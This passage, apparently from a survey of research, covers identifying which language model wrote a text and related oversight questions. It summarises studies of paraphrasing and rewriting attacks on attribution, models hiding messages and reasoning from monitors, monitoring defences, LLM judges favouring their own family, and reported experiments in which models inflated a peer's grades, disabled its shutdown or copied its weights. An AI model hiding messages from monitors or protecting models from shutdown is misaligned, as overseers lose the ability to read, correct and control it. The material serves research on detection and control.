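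In the earlier toy case, a reader could name the right model from its first word 60% of the time. Model A opened with "Certainly" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "Yes" 20%, while model B opened with "Certainly" 30% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "Yes" 40%. If a paraphraser changes every "Certainly" to "Sure", model A's texts open with "Sure" 80% of the time and model B's 60% of the time.

A reader who still relies on the old rates thinks "Sure" is equally likely from either model, so they have to guess when they see it, and they are right only 55% of the time overall. A reader who has studied labelled paraphrases knows that "Sure" is now more likely to come from model A, and is still right 60% of the time. The paraphraser has changed which word carries the information without destroying any of it. If it changed every opening to "Sure", the opening would carry no information, and both readers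 would be right half the time.

A paraphraser that treats every source alike can never make two sources easier to tell apart. If P and Q are the distributions of the two models' original texts, and P′ and Q′ are the distributions after paraphrasing, then

TV(P′, Q′) ≤ TV(P, Q).

Paraphrasing cannot add information about which model wrote a text if the paraphraser sees only the text itself, a standard result called the data-processing inequality. The paraphraser's own habits appear in every paraphrase, whichever model wrote the original. A classifier trained on paraphrases can learn to ignore those habits, while one trained on originals may wrongly treat them as evidence of which model wrote the text.

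Training probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies. Tripto and colleagues also had less data, with fewer than 500 training texts per author in each collection, compared with Sun and colleagues' 10,000. The type of model matters too, since even with retraining, Sun and colleagues' accuracy on base models fell from 87.3% to 71.7% after paraphrasing, much more than on chat models.

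Still, classifiers trained on original text also do badly on paraphrases of newer models' writing. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries of the same documents by versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Classifiers trained on unaltered summaries identified the right model 85.9% of the time, but at most 38.7% of the time after Dipper had paraphrased the summaries (chance is 25%).

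A monitor trained on models' ordinary output is in the same position as these classifiers when an unknown program has reworded the text it receives. A recipient who knows which paraphraser was used, and can run it on texts from known sources, is in the position of Sun and colleagues' classifier. A company that runs the paraphraser can put its monitor in that position too by training it on paraphrased examples, or it can simply give the monitor the original texts.

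### Different kinds of rewriting

More thorough rewriting generally hides the source better. In the 2023 experiment, Pegasus, which paraphrases one sentence at a time, lowered the classifier's score the least. Even after three rounds of Pegasus, the score was higher than after one round of ChatGPT, PaLM 2 or Dipper, all of which can rewrite a passage as a whole. A sentence-by-sentence paraphraser keeps the points in the same order and can't easily merge or split sentences. But Pegasus also differs from the others in design and ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working sentence by sentence. The amount of text rewritten also matters. Full paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of Modarres and colleagues' classifier much more than partial paraphrasing did.

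The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the kind of text. After one ChatGPT paraphrase, the BERT classifier's score fell from 0.77 to 0.43 on scientific abstracts and from 0.82 to 0.32 on opinions posted to Reddit. Tripto and colleagues suggest that formal writing sounds much the same whoever produces it, so a paraphraser changes its style less.

They also tried to measure how much paraphrasing changed the style and content of each text, and by their measures style changed much more. The two measures have different scales, so the changes aren't directly comparable, but the classifiers' results also suggest that style changed more. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was the weakest on the original texts, at 0.61, but after a ChatGPT paraphrase it scored 0.35, slightly better than BERT. Word frequencies partly reflect a text's subject, which a paraphraser has to keep.

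Sun and colleagues' retrained classifiers coped much better with translations, which keep the content, than with summaries, which discard much of it. Without retraining, a change of language is a serious obstacle. When Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on eight models' English answers and tested it on the same models' Chinese answers, it was right 39.0% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a classifier trained on Chinese. (The first classifier also had to do without the wording features, since English words are little help in recognising Chinese text.)

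Results on human authors show that content alone can help identify who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite people's texts to hide their style, then asked two models to name the authors. Accuracy on peer reviews whose authorship had never been public fell from about 41% to about 15%. On research papers, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, probably because a paper's subject narrows down who could have written it. In a separate test, Opus 5.5 was given only the titles and abstracts of 34 papers and asked to suggest two researchers who work on each problem. It named one of the paper's authors 53% of the time.

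A language model has no research speciality that could identify it, so the content of its output probably helps less with attribution when its instructions fix the subject.

### Giving every model the same role

A company could also try to hide the differences from the start by telling every model to write in the same way. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large the same instructions to act as a political analyst. They assessed 55 political statements, and Dietrich removed anything that openly identified the models.

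A small classifier was trained on assessments of some statements and tested on assessments of others. It chose among five labels, the fifth being "unknown" for text by two other models, and scored an F1 of 0.991. On 24 entirely new statements, it scored 0.978. One clue was GPT-5.2's frequent use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

White and colleagues had found that different instructions can make two instances of one model sound different. Dietrich found that different models still sound different when given the same instructions. But Dietrich's classifier was trained on text the models wrote as political analysts, so the result doesn't show that a classifier trained on everyday answers would recognise them in that role.

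Dietrich argues that only paraphrasing the output would fully remove the signal. Judging by Sun and colleagues' results, a reader who had trained on paraphrases could still detect it even then.

Asking a model to mimic a different style may not hide its identity either. According to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of fingerprinting methods, Bitton and colleagues used a group of classifiers whose precision held up under such prompts. Precision is the share of the classifiers' attributions that are correct, so it could be high even if they left many disguised texts unidentified.

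### Making one model sound like another

Simple disguise tools can reduce a classifier's accuracy much more for some models than for others. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) tested a classifier against Mutant-X, a program that tries to mislead classifiers by altering a text without changing its meaning. Accuracy fell by 0.61% on text from OPT-66B, an older Meta model, but by 14% to 17% on text from GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003 and LLaMA-65B.

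Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite summaries so that classifiers would attribute them to a particular wrong model. The table gives averages over every pairing of the four commercial models, using classifiers trained only on unaltered summaries.

| Rewriter | Classifier no longer names the true source | Classifier names the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Dipper (no target) | 61.3% | 20.4% |
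| Best earlier method | 75.2% | 33.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues' rewriter | 85.7% | 60.8% |

Hiding a text's source is clearly easier than making the text look like a chosen model's. Dipper's second figure is a third of its first, as expected from a paraphraser with no target when there are three wrong answers. The purpose-built rewriter did far better but still failed to produce the intended attribution about 39% of the time.

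Claude was, on average, the hardest of the four models to imitate. When summaries were rewritten to imitate Claude, the classifiers attributed them to Claude 39.7% of the time on average, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three models. Claude's rate ranged from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news.

The rewriter, itself a small version of Google's open model Gemma, probably also left traces of its own style. On news summaries, its success rate fell from 70.2% to 41.4% when the researchers added Gemma to the classifiers' list of possible answers. The rewriter's style can't be the whole explanation, because adding a Qwen model instead also lowered the rate, to 48.0%. With further training, the rewriter could disguise Gemma's own summaries as a chosen commercial model's 68.3% of the time, even with Gemma on the list.

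The disguise did not seem to reduce accuracy much. On one automatic measure of whether the source document supported the summary, the rewriter scored 0.659, compared with 0.667 for the best earlier method. On another it scored 0.623, compared with 0.645. But these measures check only what a summary says, so they would not penalise one that had lost an important point.

A defender who obtained samples of the rewriter's output could train a classifier on them, and Sun and colleagues' results with ordinary paraphrases suggest that this would recover some accuracy. It might even work unusually well, because the rewriter knows which model wrote each summary and can treat each source differently. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't apply, and the rewriting could add new clues about the source.

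### Imitating people

Machine text that imitates a person is a harder test for a detector because the rewriting is meant to remove the machine style altogether. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, first tested ordinary rewriting, using a detector that compared the style of each text with 100 examples of the original model's unaltered writing. The detector separated machine texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.98 before rewriting, 0.99 after GPT-4o mini paraphrased the machine texts, and 0.98 after GPT-4o mini rewrote them to imitate particular people.

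The researchers conclude that such rewriting fails to erase the original model's fingerprint. Their test can't quite establish that, because the detector only had to separate machine text from human text. If GPT-4o mini had replaced another model's style with its own, the text would still have looked machine-written. The finding is therefore compatible with the 2023 experiment, in which paraphrases remained recognisable as machine writing but were attributed to the wrong model.

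Rivera Soto and colleagues then trained a paraphraser specifically to imitate individual people and avoid detection. None of their detectors worked well against it when given only one text. Pooling five blog posts was enough to restore detection, but Reddit comments remained hard to detect with up to 50 pooled. The imitation also changed the meaning somewhat more than ordinary paraphrasing did. Its average similarity to the original was 0.85, on a scale where 1 means no change, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o mini's paraphrases.

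Prompting alone has generally been less effective at disguising authorship. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models still struggled to imitate everyday writers, and *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that prompted imitations did not get past verification.

Newer models may be better at imitating people they already know. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that person's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. It named the intended person from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it both said it knew and could identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that met neither condition. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, it may have been recognising its own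 idea of the person, and the imitations might not have fooled a human reader or a different model.

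## Whether models recognise and respond to their relatives' output

An outside classifier may be able to tell two models' outputs apart even if the models themselves can't. The classifier learns from thousands of labelled texts, whereas a model reading a message while working usually has no labelled examples and must rely on what it learned in training.

The model's one advantage over an outsider without its weights is that it computes each token's probability as it processes a text. Its own text tends to get high probabilities, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether models can use this information to identify who wrote a text.

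### Testing self-recognition

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tests. In the pairwise test, the model gets a request and two answers, and must pick the answer it wrote in another conversation. In the individual test, it gets one answer and must classify it as its own or not. A model has no memory of its other conversations, so "its own text" means text from any instance with the same weights.

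The pairwise test is easier because the reader sees a text from each source. In the earlier toy case, the best possible accuracy rises from 60% to 63% if the reader sees one opening word from each model and has to match each word to its model.

Early results disagreed. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had models write summaries and then try to recognise them. They reported that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from human text in both tests. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) notes that even the small Llama 2 7B showed some ability without special training. Also in 2024, Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models in Davidson's study chose whichever answer seemed best. A strong model that does this will often choose its own answer, so it can score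 well without recognising its own text.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When asked whether they had written a given text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Both averages are below the 90% that a model would score by always answering "no". Some models almost never identified a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of them.

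The same models also had to choose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. Their written reasoning often associated good writing with those two families.

St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models and gave equal weight to a model's own texts and other models' texts, so always answering "no" scores 50%. They too found that models tend to claim the better answer as their own. In the pairwise test, how often a model picked its own text as the better answer accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised that text. Models recognised their own text very well when the other text came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

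To allow for this, the researchers estimated how each model would do against a writer with the same score on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. These are some of their estimates (chance is 50%):

| Model | Pairwise test | Individual test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 55.4% |
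| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Average of all models | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Equal Arena scores don't guarantee that two particular answers are equally good, and the researchers didn't control for length or correctness. A model may also prefer its own style, which would raise its pairwise score even if it couldn't tell which answer was its own. The individual test is closer to the situation of a model that receives a single report, and most models scored little better than chance on it.

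In another version of the individual test, the candidate answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. This setup resembles a safety technique in which a trusted model edits an untrusted model's replies. At equal Arena scores, all 12 models in this test came within five percentage points of chance.

Models may also be able to notice such edits by checking their earlier internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can do this to distinguish words they intended from words that someone else inserted. This presumably helps only within one conversation, since a model has no earlier intentions to check when it reads a message from another instance.

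### A model's own text and a sibling's

Average accuracies like those in the table don't show how often a model mistakes a sibling's text for its own, because they combine results for siblings with results for other companies' models. The 21 models included three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1 8B's score, for example, depends on how well it rejected text by Claude and DeepSeek as well as text by the other two Llama 3.1 models.

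A model might be expected to mistake a sibling's text for its own more often than an unrelated model's. If it claims whatever text it finds most predictable, it will tend to claim its relatives' text too. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this predictability for four families of open models. On average, a model gave each token of an answer from its own family about twice the probability it gave each token of an answer from another family.

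A new model's training data may also contain little or nothing about it, since most of its training has to happen before release. In Desai and colleagues' tests, when the best detectors failed to name the exact model, they usually named an older model from the same company. In one explanation from Bai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. So a model could recognise its own style and still give the wrong name, which makes naming a poor test of self-recognition.

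### Recognising families in anonymised political analysis

Dietrich's 2026 study of political analysis also tested whether language models could identify which model wrote an assessment without fine-tuning. Dietrich gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 anonymised assessments by four models, including itself, and a list of the candidates. It named the correct model 70.4% of the time. Dietrich gives the chance level as 20%, but with four candidates it is 25%.

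Claude recognised 79.1% of its own texts, compared with 62.2% of GPT-5.2's and 43.6% of Mistral Large's. Dietrich treats this as tentative evidence of self-recognition, but it is weak because Claude recognised even more of Gemini 2.5 Flash's texts (96.9%). The published scores also imply that about a quarter of the texts it labelled "Claude" came from other models.

Claude's accuracy rose to 99.6% when its prompt included 40 labelled examples. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance without examples and reached only 38.7% with them. The examples matter because an agent may see messages labelled with their authors' names in its normal work. If someone later removed the names, a capable agent might still recognise the authors from what it had already seen.

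All four candidates came from different companies, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude could tell its own analysis from that of another Claude model.

### Favouring a relative's answers

Companies often use a model as a judge to compare other models' answers, rank products or choose training data. If a judge prefers its own family's answers, the simplest explanation is that those answers are better, so researchers have to separate quality from favouritism.

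Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families each compare answers from every pair of families, but no judge scored an answer it had written itself. Differences in answer quality distorted the obvious measure of bias, which is how much more often a judge votes for its own family than for others. Qwen looked heavily biased by this measure and Yi not at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's weaker.

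The researchers instead kept the family of the answer fixed and compared the judges:

same-family bias = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

If Qwen's answers are simply better, all the judges should favour them, and the difference should be near zero.

| Answers by | Support from own family's judge | Average support from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
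| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family's answers did better when the judge came from the same family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. To check whether unmeasured differences in quality explained this, two people compared some of the answers without knowing which models had written them. Accounting for their verdicts didn't reduce the bias. Those verdicts are a noisy measure of quality, though, because the two people agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

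The order of the answers was an even larger problem. In 55.4% of comparisons, swapping the two answers changed which one the judge chose. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which may have hidden some family bias.

Familiar wording seems to account for much of the bias. When the researchers adjusted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the estimated effect of shared family shrank by 61% but did not disappear. A judge can therefore favour a relative's answer without recognising its source, by preferring text it can easily predict. However, the adjustment doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

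Another way to control for quality is to look only at wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Weak judges make many mistakes on hard questions, and this comparison avoids counting all of those mistakes as self-preference.

St. Amand and colleagues found more direct evidence that recognition can lead to preference. They fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text, then had each model rank a set of answers. In the condition with the largest effect, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

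But the third model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower in five of seven conditions. The effect was also strongest when the training most resembled the judging task. Part of the effect may arise because a model trained to pick certain texts when asked one question keeps picking them when asked another.

Paraphrasing both answers before the judge sees them should reduce any part of the bias that comes from familiar wording, though a judge that favours its relatives' choice of points might still do so. The expected reduction is an inference from Awuni and colleagues' probabilities, not a measured result, and the 61% isn't an estimate of how much paraphrasing would help. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing self-preference by changing the style of responses or the data used in post-training.

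### Protecting other models

Dietrich's concern about recognition comes from a finding that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models tasks that, done faithfully, would lead to another model's shutdown. In one task, the model had to grade a poorly performing peer against a minimum score. In another, it had to move files off a server that was about to close, under rules that left the peer's weights behind.

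All eight models sometimes protected the peer, although nobody had told them to. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights elsewhere. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with which it had a good working history. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know what caused the behaviour.

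*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same direction of effect in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results for Gemini when they reran their own test, so the 99.7% figure may not describe the current model.

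These experiments didn't test whether models can recognise a peer from its writing. The models learned about the peer from a company file, a prompt or a stored memory that described their past work together.

The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI peer. This counts against the idea that the behaviour is loyalty to other AI systems. It also suggests that hiding a peer's identity might not prevent the behaviour, because a model that protects any colleague with a good record doesn't need to know which model the colleague is.

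*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) is the closest test of whether a peer's identity affects a model's judgement. It used the same political-analysis system. Three models scored a statement, saw one another's scores and reasons, and could then revise their own. Dietrich measured how far they moved towards their peers' scores, once with the models' names visible and once with them hidden.

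When GPT-5.2 played all three roles, the average movement was 0.65 with names and 0.57 without. When three different models took part, it was 0.39 with names and 0.42 without. None of the differences was statistically significant. Hiding the names did not change the writing style, so any model that could recognise its peers by style could still have done so. Potter and colleagues showed that models may protect a peer they have been told about, and Dietrich showed that Claude can often identify a model family from anonymised text. Neither result shows a model recognising a relative from its wording and then protecting it.

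### Subliminal learning

Training a model on a relative's text can also influence it, even if it doesn't recognise the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that didn't fit the required format, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model they had used to make the teacher.

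The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned owls. Numbers from a teacher without the trait had no such effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers didn't contain an ordinary code for "owl", since a different model should have been able to learn that too.

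A simplified version of the mathematics shows why the starting weights matter. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes them slightly, to θ + εΔ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about εJΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change in proportion to

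εJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change, Δ, is proportional to ε‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore tends to pull the student's weights in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds. The argument also covers only one small step and doesn't show that the pull will be strong enough to change the student's behaviour.

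Subliminal learning doesn't require the student to detect a message. It works by changing the student's weights, which doesn't happen when one instance reads another's report. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's examples in the student's context instead of training on them, the student didn't acquire the trait. Subliminal learning is therefore a reason for care when training one model on a relative's output, but it isn't evidence that two running instances can signal to each other.

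Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappeared when training adjusted all the student's weights rather than adding a compact LoRA update. With LoRA, the effect first grew and then shrank as the update got larger. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. A Qwen student trained with its default system prompt didn't show the trait when tested without one. Developers often use LoRA, so an effect confined to it could still matter in practice.

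However, checking a student model only for the teacher's original trait, such as a fondness for owls, may miss other changes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests for one such change by measuring whether a teacher with one trait makes a student more likely to give answers associated with another.

Paraphrasing seems to weaken the effect. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, were usually enough to suppress the transfer.

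## Paraphrasing as a defence against hidden messages

In the paraphrase defence, a trusted model rewords what one instance writes, and only the rewritten version reaches the second instance. If the paraphraser worked purely from the meaning, two reports that differed only in using "large" or "big" would produce the same rewordings with the same probabilities. The second instance could then learn nothing about which word the first had chosen. Real paraphrasers copy some of the original wording. Suppose one keeps the sender's word a fifth of the time and otherwise picks "large" or "big" at random. The reader then sees the intended word 60% of the time. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the information left in this choice is

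1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits.

The sender would need about 35 such choices to convey what one choice conveyed before.

Paraphrasing fully removes a hidden message only if the paraphraser does not preserve the signal and the text's meaning cannot carry a message. A paraphraser could preserve the signal by copying too much of the wording, or by recognising the code and reproducing it. Another instance of the sender's model would therefore be a poor choice, because it shares whatever associations the sender relies on. The meaning can usually carry some information too, because a faithful paraphraser keeps the writer's choice of facts, so in practice the defence can only limit how much hidden information gets through.

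### The first careful measurement

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured that limit. The paper mainly concerns a model that hides messages for itself. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model could hide some of its steps in the wording, where a human reader wouldn't notice them. The same ability would let instances of the model communicate secretly with each other.

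Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to hide one step of its reasoning in innocuous wording, to show that this was possible. The hidden step helped the model work out a user's politics and agree with the user. Its stated opinions matched the user's 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. In two of the six training runs, the model did not learn to use the code for hiding the step accurately, even though the researchers had supplied it.

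Models of the time didn't seem to hide messages in their reasoning on their own. Earlier experiments had found that the exact phrasing of a model's reasoning made little difference to its answers on maths and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt therefore built their own senders and receivers, using programs that could call language models any number of times. They expected these to hide messages better than a model working alone, which would make this a hard test of the defence.

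In each trial, the sender answered a question while hiding a random message in the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answer, and the receiver tried to recover the message from the paraphrase. GPT-4 then judged the quality of the original answer and the paraphrase by comparing each with a reference answer. The questions came from a set of 256 general requests and a set of 254 maths problems.

If a message has n bits and arrives complete in a fraction f of the trials, the estimated number of bits that get through per answer is

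C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For long messages, this is roughly n × f. A 30-bit message that arrived complete 5% of the time would count as about 1.2 bits. The formula treats every incomplete message as noise and so ignores partial leaks, but two other ways of estimating the capacity led to similar conclusions.

Before paraphrasing, some of the methods hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering the answer's quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt convert to less than 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that damaged the answers most still conveyed more than 1 bit per answer after paraphrasing.

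At 3 bits per kilobyte, about 170 words of text can carry enough hidden information to pick out one of eight possibilities. A message that, without paraphrasing, would take only twenty choices between two synonyms needs nearly 7 kilobytes at this rate, or more than 1,000 words.

That would make hidden reasoning mostly useless to a model, as Roger and Greenblatt conclude, but at 3 bits per kilobyte, a longer text can still hide more in total. For long reasoning, they suggest paraphrasing at several points, so that the model has to continue from a reworded version before it can hide much. This helps less when one instance sends many reports to another. At the full rate, a receiver that kept everything it read could collect 300 bits from 100 kilobytes of reports, more than enough for a 128-bit encryption key.

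### How good the paraphraser has to be

Roger and Greenblatt tried two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. In the plain version, they told it to keep all the information in the answer. In the context-aware version, they showed it the question and told it to keep only the relevant information. They concluded that hiding more than 3 bits per kilobyte would be very difficult, assuming the context-aware version is used with a separate check that penalises odd-looking answers.

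The check matters because some messages pose as ordinary content, which a paraphraser will tend to keep. Suppose the paraphraser notices such a message with probability q and deletes it, while the receiver independently notices it with the same probability. The message gets through only if the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the expected amount is about

n × q × (1 − q).

For a 30-bit message and a q of 0.9, that is 2.7 bits. A paraphraser that catches nine messages in ten can still let through a useful amount of information. The check ruled out the most obvious methods, but a sender that first screened its own answers for anything suspicious still got through about 2 bits per answer.

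A trusted paraphraser also has to be too weak to read the hidden message but strong enough to understand the text. Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4 in most of their tests, and on the maths problems its paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality. It might fail on harder texts, because a weak model may be unable to replace a well-chosen example with another, or may not know which parts of a program it can safely change. The problem would grow if the best models became much more capable than the best model that can't hide messages.

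Roger and Greenblatt didn't test a stronger paraphraser or a second rewrite, so their experiment doesn't show how much either would help. In Tripto and colleagues' attribution tests, the first rewrite had by far the largest effect, but this may not hold for deliberate messages, which, unlike accidental fingerprints, may be designed to survive rewriting.

### What rewording costs

On the general requests, paraphrasing lowered the quality of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8%, as measured by how often the judge preferred them to the reference. On the maths problems, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. However, the judge rated only how good the written reasoning looked on the maths problems, and the researchers ignored whether the final answer was right.

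At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because the smaller model was only twice as fast. The delay could matter more than the money when agents exchange many messages in sequence. Roger and Greenblatt expect paraphrasing to lower quality only a little in work such as planning or medicine, where the ideas matter most, and more in tasks such as poetry, where the exact wording matters.

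### Measuring a message by its usefulness

Roger and Greenblatt could count the bits that survived paraphrasing because they knew what message each sender had hidden, but a company watching its own models doesn't know whether there is a message. The classical way to detect one is to compare a suspicious text with ordinary text. This requires a reliable sample of the same model's writing without hidden messages, and some methods of hiding leave no statistical trace.

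*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* instead compares how much a text helps two readers. The "receiver" is the model that may know the code. The "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt a task with and without the text, and the difference between their gains is the steganographic gap:

gap = (receiver's score with the text − its score without) − (sentinel's score with the text − its score without).

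Suppose both models answer a yes-or-no question and are right half the time without the text. With the text, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three-quarters of the receiver's gain from the text is unavailable to the sentinel.

The researchers tested the measure on models that had to track a series of coin flips. They trained one model to reason in private code words, and its written reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 points. A sentinel that knew only some of the code words gained 37 points from the same reasoning, which gives a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that knew none of them.

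When the receiver and the sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero. A second instance of the sender's model is therefore useless as a sentinel, although it might be good at decoding messages. A test with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that reasoned in a cipher seemed to suggest that relatives are better at decoding too. With the most training, the normalised gap was 0.20 with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 1.00 with GPT-5. But GPT-5 often returned an empty reply when given the cipher, so it may have refused the task rather than failed at it.

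The gap will be near zero if the company tests whether a text helps with one decision and the hidden message concerns another. A weak sentinel can produce a gap even when the text contains no hidden message, because it understands less of the text than the receiver does. The measure also misses a message that the receiver stores and acts on only after the test has ended.

### Removing a message or exposing it

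Paraphrasing can close the gap by making the text less useful to the receiver or more useful to the sentinel. To encourage paraphrases that help the sentinel, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to paraphrase the coded coin-flip reasoning. They rewarded it for reducing the gap and penalised it when the receiver's answers got worse. This paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, while another trained only to keep the receiver's answers correct did not. The first paraphraser worked mostly by putting the reasoning into words the sentinel could use.

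The successful paraphraser translated the hidden message, so the receiver still got the information but everyone else could read it too. This suits a company that is checking a model's reasoning, because removing the hidden steps would also remove the evidence. Translation is less suitable for stopping two instances from coordinating, unless a monitor reads the translated message before the second instance does. Training the paraphraser also required a receiver that knew the code and a task on which the message helped, and a company may have neither.

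### Gentle and aggressive rewriting

The same paper tested ordinary paraphrasing on summaries of loan applications. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 model to hide one fact about the applicant in each summary and to use that fact to predict whether the loan had been approved. The model was always right when it could read the hidden fact. Predictions based only on the financial details could reach about 70% accuracy, and guessing gave 50%.

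They tried two signals in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. A gentle paraphraser had instructions to keep every detail and standardise the style, while an aggressive one had instructions to disrupt every possible hidden signal. These are the ranges of the receiver's accuracy:

| Location of the signal | Original | Gentle paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
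| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The gentle paraphraser reliably removed only one of the six signals, even though those in the wording and formatting were simple. Its instructions came from a prompt written for mathematical reasoning, so they may have been a poor fit for loan summaries. Still, an instruction to keep the meaning and change the words is evidently not precise enough to remove such signals reliably.

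Even the low figures may overstate how well paraphrasing protects against hidden messages. The receiver was trained only on original summaries, and attribution classifiers trained that way also did badly on paraphrases until researchers retrained them. For one signal, the receiver's accuracy was 38%, which is worse than guessing, so reversing its answers would have given 62%.

*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) also found that signals carried by a text's content survived ordinary paraphrasing better than signals carried by its wording. But a paraphraser told what to look for reduced the share of messages recovered by 58 to 72 percentage points.

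Aggressive rewriting also damaged the loan summaries. A language model compared 600 originals with their paraphrases and judged that the aggressive paraphraser had degraded the content in 16% of cases, and the gentle one in 3%. The same underlying model did the paraphrasing and the judging, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half".

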